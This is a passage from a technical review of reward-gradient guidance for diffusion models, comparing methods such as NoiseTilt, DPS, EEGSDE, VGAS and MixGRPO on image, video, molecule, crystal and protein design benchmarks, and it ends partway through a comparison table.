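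*DiffRGD* (2026) also keeps each step on a sphere, but draws the radius at random from the distribution of Gaussian noise lengths. For a 256 × 256 image, these lengths vary by about 0.16%, so the random radius can make little difference. Any advantage over DSG would have to come from how it chooses the step's direction.

### Making the gradient look like noise

Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*, require each step to resemble random noise in many more ways than its length. They subtract the predicted mean from the next sample and divide by σ. An ordinary sampler leaves pure Gaussian noise, ε. DPS leaves

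ε + (λ_t / σ) g

where λ_t is the guidance weight at that step. The extra term is a structured pattern, such as an outline or a patch of colour, which was never part of the noise in the model's training images. Its effect on the total length can be almost invisible. FLUX latents have 65,536 numbers, so the noise has a length of about 256. Adding a pattern a tenth as long raises the total length by only 0.5%, but it moves the sample 26 standard deviations in one direction.

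The exact guidance term also shifts the mean, but it leads to samples that the base model could have produced. The shift is a mistake when it is too large or contains patterns that don't occur in realistic images, as is often the case with approximate guidance.

Before adding the gradient to a step, NoiseTilt changes it to look like typical Gaussian noise. This operation, called whitening, has three parts:

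1. Divide the gradient into small tiles of 4 or 64 numbers and sort the numbers in each tile. Then compare numbers of the same rank across tiles, such as the smallest in each. Clip any that fall outside the range expected of Gaussian noise, and put all the numbers back in their original places.
2. Apply similar limits to the mean and spread of each tile.
3. Repeat the process after a Fourier transform, which exposes stripes and other repeating patterns, and after another transform that mixes distant numbers together.

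If a bright stripe fills some tiles, for example, even the smallest numbers in those tiles are too large, and clipping pulls them down. The limits are 99.99% confidence intervals, so real noise passes through almost unchanged. They are also much stricter than separate limits on each number. The 99.99% interval is 7.8 wide for a single Gaussian number, but only 0.04 wide for the middle value of 65,536 sorted numbers.

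NoiseTilt then mixes the whitened gradient w with fresh noise and uses the result in place of ε:

ε̃ = √ρ w + √(1 − ρ) ε

If w were independent Gaussian noise, the square roots would keep the variance at exactly 1. The guidance strength ρ ranges from 0 to 1, and the main image tests used 0.3.

Hwang and colleagues describe NoiseTilt as leaving the mean unchanged, but x_t determines w, so the method shifts the mean by σ√ρ w and reduces the random part of the noise. The shift looks like noise in the properties that whitening checks, but it can still be extreme along the gradient. If the whitened gradient keeps a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the original, as they suppose, a step with ρ = 0.1 moves about 8 standard deviations along the gradient. Matching that by random search would take roughly 170 trillion draws.

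### Results on FLUX

The main test used 45 animal prompts, 25 sampling steps and the LAION aesthetic score as the reward. Most competing methods had 500 network evaluations per image, enough for 20 complete runs. DPS was combined with best-of-n to use these evaluations. SVDD, a search method without gradients, tries 20 random noises at every step and keeps the best. The last three columns show held-out rewards. VQAScore is a vision-language model's estimate of how well the image matches its prompt.

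| Method | NFE | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 25 | 6.03 | 0.276 | 1.05 | 0.964 |
| Best-of-n | 500 | 6.73 | 0.289 | 1.14 | 0.960 |
| DPS with best-of-n | 500 | 6.76 | 0.286 | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| SVDD | 500 | 7.14 | 0.281 | 1.03 | 0.951 |
| NoiseTilt | 25 | 7.45 | 0.293 | 1.26 | 0.973 |
| NoiseTilt with best-of-n | 500 | 7.97 | 0.293 | 1.17 | 0.961 |

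NoiseTilt had a higher aesthetic score than every competing method, with a twentieth of the evaluations. That count leaves out backward passes, so the speedup over search methods is less than twentyfold. It is closer to sevenfold if a backward pass through the generator takes twice as long as a forward pass, as Jeon and Kim measured. Whitening adds only 8% to the time of a guided step.

DPS's guidance was probably very weak in this comparison, since it added just 0.03 to the score of plain best-of-n. The test doesn't show how DPS would have scored, or how its images would have looked, at a higher strength. But Jeon and Kim, a separate team, also found that NoiseTilt far outscored DPS on a four-step generator, and NoiseTilt raised PickScore in Hwang's tests. On another generator, Z-Image, NoiseTilt raised the aesthetic score from 5.76 to 7.35 with 25 evaluations, while the best competing method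 reached 6.24 with 500. ImageReward stayed almost the same, at 1.28 versus 1.29 without guidance.

Hwang's team didn't compare NoiseTilt with MPGD or DSG, but one of their controls takes nearly the same step as DSG with w = 0.4. This control replaces whitening with rescaling to the length of typical noise. The next table compares it with other treatments of the gradient, all at ρ = 0.3 and 25 evaluations. The Fourier method, from earlier work, forces blocks of frequencies to have exactly the expected strength.

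| Treatment of the gradient | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.24 | 0.298 | 1.29 |
| Right length only | 7.10 | 0.279 | 0.89 |
| Fourier method | 7.21 | 0.290 | 1.14 |
| Full whitening | 7.45 | 0.293 | 1.26 |

Correcting only the length raised the aesthetic score but lowered ImageReward below its unguided value of 1.05. Full whitening did better on every measure, which is good evidence that the finer statistics of noise matter.

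The run with an untreated gradient had the highest held-out rewards, but its aesthetic score barely rose, probably because the gradient was so small compared with the noise that it gave almost no guidance. ImageReward was also 1.28 with full whitening at a very low strength (ρ = 0.01). NoiseTilt's higher held-out rewards on FLUX therefore probably come mostly from other differences between its sampler and the unguided one, not from the aesthetic gradient.

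Whitening also doesn't make strong guidance safe. Raising ρ from 0.3 to 1 increased the aesthetic score to 7.76 but lowered ImageReward to 0.96.

### A video test

For video, Hwang and colleagues guided Wan2.1 on 200 prompts with VideoReward, a preference model that scores motion, visual quality and how well the video matches the prompt. Each method made one video per prompt with about 25 network evaluations. The other columns are measures from VBench, a set of automatic video tests.

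| Method | VideoReward | Share of videos with strong motion | Aesthetic quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.40 | 0.930 | 0.610 | 0.959 |
| DPS | −0.13 | 0.935 | 0.587 | 0.940 |
| FreeDoM | −0.21 | 0.690 | 0.588 | 0.959 |
| NoiseTilt | 3.47 | 0.950 | 0.612 | 0.959 |

NoiseTilt raised the target reward by far the most, while the held-out measures stayed close to their unguided values. DPS and FreeDoM raised the reward much less and lowered aesthetic quality. Whitening added only 2% to the running time because the video model is much larger.

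The held-out measures suggest that NoiseTilt did little damage, but they don't confirm an improvement as large as the one in VideoReward. None of them directly tests whether a video matches its prompt. The paper lists subject and background consistency under text alignment, but in VBench these scores measure whether the subject and background look the same from frame to frame.

### What held-out rewards can show

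A held-out reward is most useful when its weaknesses differ from those of the target reward. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* makes this difference a condition for using PickScore and ImageReward as stand-ins for human judgement. The usual image rewards may not meet this condition, because they were trained on similar human choices and can all give higher scores to vivid colours. Guidance that makes a picture more colourful can raise both an aesthetic score and HPSv2 even if nobody likes the picture more.

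A fall in a held-out reward is therefore more informative than a rise. When the target reward goes up and a similar held-out reward goes down, as with gradients that had only the right length, the sampler has probably exploited something specific to the target model. When both go up, the images may be better, or the two models may share a bias.

Counting is a better test because it has a right answer. In another experiment, Hwang and colleagues asked FLUX for a given number of objects, up to 90, and used one counting network as the reward and another to check the results. They combined NoiseTilt with a search for good starting noise and allowed 1,000 evaluations per image. By the reward network's count, the error fell from 16.4 to 0.045. By the second network's count, the images were still off by 2.3 objects on average, compared with 16.7 without guidance, and 37.5% had exactly the right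 number, compared with 5%.

Most of the improvement also appeared in the judge's results, but the almost perfect target score greatly overstated the accuracy. Some of the remaining error may come from the judge, which is also a neural network. With 40 prompts, the lead over the best competing method, which got 30% exactly right, is three images.

None of these experiments measured variety or compared the outputs with real images, so they could have missed repeated poses and backgrounds like those in Lee and Lee's bird test. Hwang's team also didn't ask people to judge the images. For GLIDE, human judgements reversed the CLIP score's ranking.

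## How is gradient guidance used to design molecules and proteins?

In molecular design, the diffusion model generates the positions and types of atoms, or the letters of a DNA or protein sequence. The reward is usually a neural network's estimate of a physical property, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. In most published tests, guided designs score better on these estimates. Quantum-chemical calculations have confirmed the improvement for some small molecules. Guided crystals often had the requested feature but were unstable. Laboratory tests of guided designs are rare.

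### Atoms in space

A molecule is a list of atom positions together with a list of atom types. Turning it round doesn't change what it is, so guidance shouldn't favour any orientation. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Energy-Guided SDE for Inverse Molecular Design*, show that this holds if the reward ignores orientation and the generator treats all orientations alike. Let R be a rotation of the whole molecule, and suppose r(Rx) = r(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to the positions x and multiplying by R gives

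∇r(Rx) = R ∇r(x)

If the molecule rotates, the guidance gradient on each atom rotates with it. If shifting the whole molecule leaves the reward unchanged, the gradients on all the atoms add up to zero. Bao and colleagues subtract the average gradient anyway, so the sum is also zero for predictors whose output changes when the molecule shifts.

The predictor is usually an equivariant graph neural network, which predicts a property from the atom types and the distances between atoms. Rotation doesn't change these distances, so the predicted property stays the same.

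Atom types are harder to guide than positions because no small change turns carbon into nitrogen. Early molecular diffusion models avoid the problem by representing each type as a list of continuous values, which they noise and denoise like the positions. A reward gradient can then act on both.

### Predictors trained on noisy molecules

EEGSDE, a method by Bao and colleagues, applies classifier guidance to molecules. A network trained on noisy molecules predicts a property, and the reward is the negative squared difference between the prediction and the requested value. The generator also takes the requested value as an input, so guidance corrects sampling that is already conditioned on that value.

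The EEGSDE paper tested its method on QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules with up to nine atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, plus hydrogen. To guard against guidance that merely exploits the predictor, it trained the generator and the guiding predictor on half of the training molecules and a separate predictor for evaluation on the other half. It also recalculated the properties of 100 generated molecules with Gaussian, a quantum-chemistry program that uses no neural network.

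The table gives the average difference between the requested and actual values. HOMO and LUMO are the energies of the highest occupied and lowest unoccupied electron orbitals.

| Property | Separate predictor, unguided | Separate predictor, guided | Quantum chemistry, unguided | Quantum chemistry, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dipole moment (debye) | 1.12 | 0.78 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| Polarizability (bohr³) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 2.41 | 1.85 |
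| HOMO–LUMO gap (meV) | 671 | 487 | 775 | 532 |
| HOMO (meV) | 371 | 302 | 354 | 284 |
| LUMO (meV) | 601 | 447 | 573 | 416 |

For all five properties, the relative improvement was at least as large when measured by quantum chemistry as when measured by the separate predictor. For polarizability, it was 23% by quantum chemistry and 10% by the predictor. This is good evidence that guidance changed the molecules' actual properties rather than just exploiting a network's errors, although 100 molecules is a small sample. D-Flow, by contrast, used the same predictor to guide the molecules and to score their polarizability.

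The guided molecules were still far from precise. The separate predictor's polarizability error on real molecules is only 0.09 bohr³, so nearly all of the remaining error of 2.50 bohr³ comes from the generated molecules.

EEGSDE can also guide generation toward a target structure, represented by a fingerprint, which is a list of ones and zeros that records which chemical substructures are present. Guidance raised the similarity to the target fingerprint from 0.67 to 0.75 on QM9, but only from 0.165 to 0.193 on GEOM-Drug, a collection of larger, drug-like molecules. *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) builds on the pretrained EEGSDE model and reports lower errors on all six QM9 properties at similar molecular stability, again with separate predictors for guidance and evaluation.

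GaUDI, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses similar guidance to find molecules with useful electronic properties. The generator learns from molecules made of up to 11 fused benzene rings. The gradient of a property network then steers generation towards a good combination of ionization potential, electron affinity and HOMO–LUMO gap.

Researchers can list every molecule of this kind, which allows a hard test of the predictor. *Context-Guided Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Molecular and Protein Design* (2024) trained the generator and several guiding predictors only on molecules with poor properties, then checked whether guidance could recover better ones from withheld regions. A predictor trained with extra unlabelled molecules and a smoothness penalty did significantly better than those trained with standard regularization. The training method matters because designers usually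 want molecules better than any in the training data, and predictors are least reliable on such molecules.

### Predictors trained on clean molecules

Training-free guidance has been much less accurate on molecules. The benchmark for TFG, the algorithm that combines DPS, FreeDoM and Universal Guidance, included the six QM9 properties. *TFG-Flow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared TFG's results on these properties with those of its own method, which treats atom types as discrete. *VGAS* (Kim, 2026) later reran TFG-Flow.

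The table gives average errors, with orbital energies in meV. The "no relation" row shows the error when the requested values are unrelated to the molecules. The "atom count" row shows how well the number of atoms alone predicts each property.

| Method | Heat capacity | Dipole moment | Polarizability | Gap | HOMO | LUMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | 6.87 | 1.61 | 8.98 | 1,464 | 645 | 1,457 |
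| Atom count | 1.97 | 1.05 | 3.86 | 866 | 426 | 813 |
| DPS | 5.26 | 63.2 | 51,169 | 1,380 | 744 | no figure |
| TFG | 2.77 | 1.33 | 3.90 | 893 | 568 | 984 |
| TFG-Flow | 1.75 | 0.82 | 2.32 | 804 | 364 | 941 |
| TFG-Flow, Kim's test | 2.20 | 0.95 | 2.95 | 926 | 551 | 761 |
| EEGSDE | 0.94 | 0.78 | 2.50 | 487 | 302 | 447 |

TFG had larger errors than the atom-count baseline on all six properties, so it did worse than simply picking a molecule of the right size. DPS's error of 51,169 must come from molecules unlike anything in QM9, where even unrelated molecules have an average error of only 9. EEGSDE did best on five of the six properties, but it used both a generator trained on the requested values and a predictor trained on noisy data.

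TFG-Flow moves the atoms with the usual gradient through the clean-sample estimate, four times per step. To choose each atom's type, it draws K possible finished molecules from the generator's predictions and weights each by its reward. If draws in which an undecided atom is nitrogen hold 60% of the total weight, the atom becomes nitrogen with probability 60% when its type is revealed. This method of choosing types uses no gradient and avoids checking every combination of types. Nine atoms with four possible types each have 262,144 combinations.

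Lin and colleagues prove that the number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of atoms and types. The guarantee is weak if some molecules have weights near zero, because the number of draws also grows with the inverse square of the smallest weight. In practice, about 16 draws were enough on QM9.

TFG-Flow's average error was 20% lower than TFG's, but it also used a different generator, so the treatment of atom types may not explain the whole difference. Kim's rerun gave higher errors on five of the six properties. Stronger guidance also reduced the share of chemically valid molecules, and beyond a certain point it did so without lowering the error. Kim therefore compared methods only at settings where at least 75% of the molecules were valid.

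### Docking scores

In structure-based drug design, the generator builds a molecule inside a protein's binding pocket, whose atoms stay fixed. *General Binding Affinity Guidance for Diffusion Models in Structure-Based Drug Design* (Jian, Reidenbach and colleagues, 2024) describes BADGER, a framework for guiding this process. Its predictor estimates the score that AutoDock Vina, a program that approximates binding energy in kcal/mol, would give the molecule. More negative scores indicate stronger binding.

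The reward is minus the squared difference between the predicted score and a target. Good binders score roughly −5 to −10, but Jian and colleagues set the target at −16 or −40. The gradient is proportional to the distance from the target, so with a target of −40 it weakens by only 9% as the score improves from −6 to −9. In effect, guidance keeps pushing the score lower instead of toward a realistic value.

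A predictor trained on clean molecules guided sampling better than one trained on noisy molecules, so the sampler uses the clean-trained predictor as in DPS. However, the gradient directly changes only the atom positions. Atom types change only because the generator responds to the new positions.

The table gives average Vina scores for two generators on two data sets. The last column is for classifier-free guidance, which required training the generator with binding affinity as an input.

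| Generator | Data set | Unguided | Gradient guidance | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TargetDiff | CrossDocked2020 | −5.47 | −7.70 | −6.18 |
| TargetDiff | PDBBind | −5.90 | −6.44 | −8.13 |
| DecompDiff | PDBBind | −6.80 | −7.28 | −8.59 |

The large gain on CrossDocked2020 may be inflated because the guiding predictor's training data included the test complexes. On PDBBind, where Jian and colleagues held out the test complexes, gradient guidance improved TargetDiff's score by about 0.5, compared with 2.2 on CrossDocked2020, and classifier-free guidance did much better. The data sets differ in other ways, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference.

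Guidance hardly changed the share of valid molecules on PDBBind (98.7% without it and 98.3% with it for TargetDiff). But on CrossDocked2020 it lowered the molecules' ease-of-synthesis score from 0.58 to 0.50. Adding ease of synthesis and drug-likeness to the reward raised this score to 0.59 but halved the gain in Vina score.

Running Vina on the finished molecules guards against flaws in the neural predictor, but not against flaws in Vina itself, so Jian and colleagues looked for other signs that guidance was exploiting flaws in the scoring. Guided molecules overlapped less with the protein's atoms. Guidance also widened the margin by which molecules scored better in their intended pocket than in five randomly chosen ones, though this check still relies on Vina. Vina's scores correlate with measured binding energies, but Jian and colleagues acknowledge that they are only approximate.

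TFG-Flow produced a smaller gain, using a predictor that combined the Vina score with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Across 100 pockets, the average Vina score improved from −7.01 to −7.65, and the other two scores also improved slightly.

### Crystals that match the request and are unstable

Crystal design shows more clearly how a guided structure can satisfy the reward and still be useless. In the study mentioned earlier, de Lambilly and colleagues applied Universal Guidance to MatterGen, a diffusion model for inorganic crystals with up to 20 atoms in the repeating cell. Their rewards were geometric formulas, such as the volume per atom or the average number of neighbours of a given element, so guidance could not exploit errors in a neural reward model.

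Guidance produced the requested features. When the researchers asked for dense forms of boron, the share of structures close to the target volume rose from about 20% to 60%. They then removed duplicates, known crystals, and any structure whose energy was more than 0.2 eV per atom above that of the most stable known alternatives. A neural network estimated these energies. In the copper–silicon–phosphorus tests, its estimates differed on average by at most 0.014 eV per atom from those of density functional theory, a standard quantum-mechanical method.

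The table shows the results of requesting different numbers of phosphorus neighbours around each copper atom in that system. The final yield is the share of all generated structures that passed every filter and still had the requested feature.

| Phosphorus neighbours | Had the feature, unguided | Had the feature, guided | Final yield, unguided | Final yield, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 43% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
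| 4 | 40% | 46% | 11.9% | 16.3% |
| 6 | 2% | 6% | 0.3% | 0% |

Guidance towards four neighbours, the most common arrangement in known crystals of these elements, worked. Guidance towards three neighbours tripled the share of structures with that arrangement, but most of the resulting structures were too unstable. When de Lambilly and colleagues relaxed a sample of structures with density functional theory, about 96% changed in energy by less than 0.01 eV per atom, so slightly misplaced atoms alone don't explain the instability.

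They suggest that guidance finds "descriptor-level shortcuts", meaning arrangements that have the right number of neighbours but lack the surroundings that normally make this number stable. The same thing can happen with a neural reward, but here the reward measured the number of neighbours correctly and did not account for stability.

Each guided structure also took about 4.6 times as much computation as an unguided one, while guidance did not raise the final yield by more than about half for any of the seven targets tested. Generating and filtering more unguided structures would have produced more useful candidates with the same computation. Guidance may still help with features that the generator almost never produces, but the test with six neighbours produced no usable structures.

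### How a gradient can act on letters

DNA and protein sequences consist of letters with no values in between, so the sampler can't add a gradient to them directly. One solution is to guide the network's hidden states, the continuous numbers it computes before choosing letters. LaMBO-2, which Gruver, Stanton and colleagues introduced in *Protein Design with Guided Discrete Diffusion* (2023), adjusts these numbers at each denoising step to raise the predicted value of a property. A penalty keeps the letter probabilities close to the original ones.

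Discrete guidance, by Nisonoff and colleagues (2024), changes the rates at which the model replaces letters. The exact method multiplies the rate of going from sequence x to sequence x′ by p(y | x′) / p(y | x), where y is the desired property. A DNA sequence of 200 letters has 600 possible single-letter changes, and each needs its own run of the predictor. A first-order estimate needs only one gradient:

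log p(y | x′) − log p(y | x) ≈ ∇ log p(y | x) · (x′ − x)

Here each letter is encoded as a row of zeros with a single 1. The estimate assumes that the predictor's output changes linearly between two letters, although the predictor may never have been trained on inputs between them.

VGAS works with masked diffusion models, which start with every letter hidden and reveal some at each step. For each hidden position, the network outputs a number called a logit for each possible letter, and a higher logit means a higher probability. VGAS adds a multiple of the gradient of the expected reward to the logits. This correction comes from an earlier method, GILC, which avoids backpropagating through the denoiser.

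If only one letter is hidden, the gradient for letter k is

p_k (r_k − r̄)

where p_k is the letter's probability, r_k is the reward it would give and r̄ is the average reward. Sampling from the tilted distribution would instead require adding λ r_k to the logit. Suppose two letters would both give a reward one unit above average, but the network assigns them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. The exact correction would raise both logits equally, while the gradient raises the first fifty times as much. Guidance of this kind therefore does little for good letters that the generator rarely chooses.

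The reward network needs whole letters as input, so VGAS draws a random letter and backpropagates as if the draw were a smooth function of the logits. Because a single draw gives a noisy gradient, VGAS averages the gradient over several sets of random numbers that would all have produced the same letter. Another version, for rewards without a gradient, draws complete sequences and raises the logits of letters that appear in the sequences with higher rewards.

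VGAS also uses particle resampling on 20 candidates. At each step, it adjusts how strictly it selects among them, because their rewards become more similar during sampling.

Kim compared the samples with a known tilted distribution on a 64 × 64 grid. The distance to the target was 0.077 with GILC and 0.025 after averaging the gradient, compared with 0.016 for samples from the target itself. Adding selection made almost no further difference on this test, although it accounted for most of VGAS's gain over GILC on DNA and proteins.

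### Held-out tests on sequences

Kim's main DNA test was to design enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. The reward was one network's prediction of activity. A held-out network evaluated the designs by predicting whether the DNA would be accessible in the cell, as active enhancers usually are.

| Method | Predicted activity | Passed the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.18 | 2.0% |
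| Discrete guidance | 1.10 | 0.0% |
| Best-of-n | 1.81 | 6.8% |
| Particle resampling | 4.26 | 30.9% |
| GILC | 6.21 | 83.8% |
| VGAS | 7.33 | 99.1% |

Discrete guidance raised the reward sixfold while the pass rate fell to zero, which is consistent with exploiting the predictor. Kim tuned VGAS on separate validation samples but ran discrete guidance at its default settings, so tuning might have improved the results for discrete guidance. GILC and VGAS raised both the reward and the pass rate, which makes pure exploitation less likely for those methods.

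Passing the accessibility test doesn't show that a sequence is natural, since only 2% of the generator's own sequences pass it. The VGAS sequences were less probable under the generator than unguided ones, and less varied. The loss of variety was visible in the distance from each sequence to its nearest neighbour and in the share of unique sequences, but not in the benchmark's usual diversity measure, the average difference between pairs of sequences.

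For proteins, Kim chose amino acids for a given shape, using guidance to favour higher predicted stability. A separate network, ESMFold, predicted the shape of each new sequence. The share of designs with both improved stability and the right shape rose from 34% without guidance to 82% with VGAS. The test set had only 12 proteins. ESMFold checks only the shape, so the stability gain is still only a prediction.

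On QM9, VGAS applied its correction to the atom types and moved the atom positions the same way TFG-Flow does. The version without reward gradients had the lower error on five of the six properties, but used four times as many samples per estimate. Its HOMO error was 374 meV, compared with 551 meV for TFG-Flow in the same test. About 88% of its molecules were valid, roughly the same as without guidance.

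### Designs made in the laboratory

Reward gradients contributed little to the best-known laboratory successes of protein diffusion models. RFdiffusion generates protein backbones, and a separate network then chooses the amino acids. Users can add guiding potentials, which are formulas whose gradients move the backbone during sampling, for instance to bring two chains into contact. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), Watson, Juergens and colleagues report that 19% of the binders they tested attached to their targets. Guiding potentials weren't responsible for this result, because the generator had been trained to take the target protein and the desired contact points as inputs.

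RFdiffusion's method for designing symmetric assemblies includes contact potentials, and electron microscopy confirmed several of these designs. But the sampler also imposes the symmetry directly, so the potentials are only partly responsible for the result.

Chroma, another protein generator from 2023, has a wider range of controls called conditioners. Some enforce a constraint such as symmetry, while others add the gradient of a classifier that recognises a type of fold or matches a protein to a text description. Ingraham, Baranov and colleagues made and tested 310 Chroma proteins in *Illuminating protein space with a programmable generative model*. Many folded well, and the crystal structures of two matched their designs to within about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom. These experiments are mainly evidence for the generator as a whole, not for its gradient-based conditioners.

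LaMBO-2 provides more direct evidence, because gradient guidance was part of the method that produced the designs. Gruver and colleagues used it to redesign antibodies for higher yield and tighter binding, while limiting how far the designs could depart from the starting sequences. Cells produced 99% of the designs tested, and 40% bound their targets. These figures reflect the whole procedure, including the choice of starting antibodies, so measuring the gradient's effect would require a comparison with unguided designs made from the same antibodies under the same limits.

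## How close does gradient guidance come to fine-tuning on the reward?

On FLUX, DPS and FreeDoM raise the target reward less than fine-tuning does. NoiseTilt, which makes the reward gradient resemble random noise before using it, beat a strong fine-tuned model on the target reward. But the fine-tuned model scored far higher on an aesthetic reward that neither optimised. Guiding the fine-tuned model gave the highest scores. Which approach takes less computation depends mostly on how many images people make with the same reward.

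### Putting the reward into the weights

Guidance uses the reward gradient to change one noisy sample. Fine-tuning uses the reward to change the network's weights θ, so the change carries over to every later image. If the reward is differentiable, the chain rule gives

∇_θ r(x_0) = (∂x_0/∂θ)ᵀ ∇r

The factor ∇r is the reward gradient that guidance also needs. Only its destination differs.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues called this method DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). They generate an image in 50 steps, compute its reward and backpropagate into LoRA weights, small matrices added to the network's frozen layers. AlignProp, from the same year, works similarly. Clark and colleagues found that backpropagating through only the last sampling step gave the most reward for the computation, partly because gradients can explode over all 50 steps. Their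 fastest version also adds fresh noise to the finished image, denoises it in one step and includes the reward gradient of the result. DRaFT raised aesthetic scores on 45 animal prompts more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a reinforcement learning method.

DDPO needs only the reward's value. A random sampler draws each new sample from a Gaussian around a predicted mean, and DDPO adjusts the weights to make a draw more probable if it led to a high-reward image. Newer methods, known as GRPO, generate a group of images for each prompt and give image i the advantage

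A_i = (r_i − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training then makes the steps behind above-average images more probable and the steps behind the others less probable.

GRPO is slow because it normally trains on many steps of every image. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds randomness at only 4 of the 25 steps and trains on those 4. The 4 steps start at the noisy end, where the sampler sets the layout, and move towards the clean end as training goes on. Compared with DanceGRPO, an earlier version that trains on 14 steps, MixGRPO cut the time per training iteration from 291 to 151 seconds and raised all four target rewards further.

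Reinforcement learning doesn't need the reward's gradient, so it can train directly on a test such as GenEval. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, GRPO training on GenEval raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.20, measured without classifier-free guidance, to 0.96. Flow map reward guidance reached 0.80 on another generator, but it used only differentiable rewards, with GenEval held out as a test.

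### Learning the exact guidance term

DRaFT maximises the average reward with no penalty for moving away from the original model. The optimal model would produce only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, so users have to stop training early or scale the LoRA weights down afterwards. Reinforcement learning often adds a KL penalty, and the optimal model then samples from the same tilted distribution that guidance aims at. Its score equals the original model's score plus ∇V_t, so the fine-tuned weights include the exact guidance term.

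Adjoint matching, a method by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, is designed to reach this optimum. Consider a random sampler that goes from x_t to a finished image x_0, and let M be the derivative of x_0 with respect to x_t when the sampler's later noise stays fixed. Differentiating the value function then gives

∇V_t(x_t) = E[exp(λr) λMᵀ∇r | x_t] / E[exp(λr) | x_t]

This is an average of backpropagated reward gradients in which high-reward images count exponentially more. Guidance has to estimate it from a few samples from the original model, which rarely include high-reward images. During fine-tuning, the model produces them increasingly often. Once it samples from the tilted distribution, an unweighted average of λMᵀ∇r over its images gives the correct value.

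Adjoint matching therefore generates images with the current model, carries each reward gradient back along the path using the original model's Jacobians, and trains the network to match the result. It uses a sampler with enough randomness to make the finished image independent of the starting noise. Otherwise the starting noise, whose distribution training doesn't change, would partly determine the outcome. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) credits this kind of training with better performance and less over-optimisation, but notes that it needs a differentiable reward. None of the comparisons below includes adjoint matching, so they compare guidance with fine-tuning methods that match the tilted distribution less closely.

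### PickScore on FLUX

Hwang and colleagues guided FLUX with PickScore on 100 complex prompts and ran the fine-tuned MixGRPO model on the same task. Some methods had 500 network evaluations per image, as in their aesthetic test, which is enough for 20 complete runs. DAS, which appears in the table, combines reward gradients with particle resampling.

| Method | NFE | PickScore | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | VQAScore |
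|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, unguided | 25 | 0.2054 | 5.47 | 0.232 | 0.17 | 0.801 |
| Best-of-n | 500 | 0.2146 | 5.86 | 0.262 | 0.69 | 0.802 |
| DPS with best-of-n | 500 | 0.2147 | 5.81 | 0.262 | 0.63 | 0.803 |
| DAS | 500 | 0.2139 | 5.84 | 0.257 | 0.52 | 0.799 |
| NoiseTilt | 25 | 0.2224 | 5.77 | 0.260 | 0.53 | 0.821 |
| NoiseTilt with best-of-n | 500 | 0.2327 | 5.90 | 0.282 | 0.74 | 0.802 |
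| MixGRPO | 25 | 0.2166 | 6.52 | 0.268 | 0.76 | 0.824 |
| MixGRPO, DPS and best-of-n | 500 | 0.2235 | 6.70 | 0.284 | 1.05 | 0.838 |
| MixGRPO, NoiseTilt and best-of-n | 500 | 0.2545 | 6.73 | 0.322 | 1.26 | 0.850 |

MixGRPO's main training run used HPSv2.1, PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, a preference model built on a vision-language model. If Hwang's team used the model from that run, the aesthetic score and VQAScore are the only rewards that no method in the table optimized for. MixGRPO scores 6.52 on aesthetics, compared with 5.90 for the best guided version of plain FLUX. On VQAScore, it scores about the same as 25-step NoiseTilt.

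NoiseTilt scores higher than MixGRPO on PickScore, but the comparison favors NoiseTilt in two ways. NoiseTilt optimized PickScore alone, while MixGRPO was trained on four rewards. Both runs used 25 evaluations, but NoiseTilt also needs a backward pass at every step. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, MixGRPO could make three images in the time NoiseTilt takes to make one, and keep the best.

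The test did not include MixGRPO with best-of-n alone, but the DPS row is probably close to it. On plain FLUX, DPS added only 0.0001 to the PickScore of best-of-n. If it added as little to MixGRPO, best-of-n selection accounts for nearly all of the rise from 0.2166 to 0.2235. NoiseTilt on plain FLUX would still lead at 500 evaluations, with 0.2327.

Fine-tuning with MixGRPO alone raised PickScore by 0.0112, and NoiseTilt with best-of-n alone raised it by 0.0273. Combining them raised it by 0.0491, more than the sum of the separate gains. The combination also scored highest on both held-out rewards, so guidance can still improve a fine-tuned model considerably.

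DAS did worse here than its developers' results would suggest. Kim, Kim and Park (2025) introduced it in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* as a way to sample from the tilted distribution by gradually increasing the reward's influence during the run. They report target rewards equal to or higher than those of fine-tuned models, with more variety and better scores on other rewards. In Hwang and colleagues' test on FLUX, however, DAS had a slightly lower PickScore than plain best-of-n and a clearly lower one than MixGRPO. They were testing a competitor, and resampling methods are sensitive to their settings, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it does show that the result doesn't automatically carry over to a new generator and reward.

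### The same reward on two generators

A fairer comparison gives every method the same single reward. *HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) does this with HPSv2 on 1,000 prompts, using 50 sampling steps. DyMO is a guidance method that varies its objectives during sampling. CLIP similarity is the most useful held-out measure here, since the fine-tuned models could score well on HPSv2 while matching the prompt poorly.

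| Generator | Method | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP similarity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Unguided | 0.250 | 0.11 | 0.275 | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FreeDoM | 0.278 | 0.44 | 0.282 | 120 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DyMO | 0.294 | 0.69 | 0.290 | 162 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DanceGRPO | 0.293 | 0.69 | 0.275 | 3 |
| FLUX | Unguided | 0.307 | 1.02 | 0.265 | 15 |
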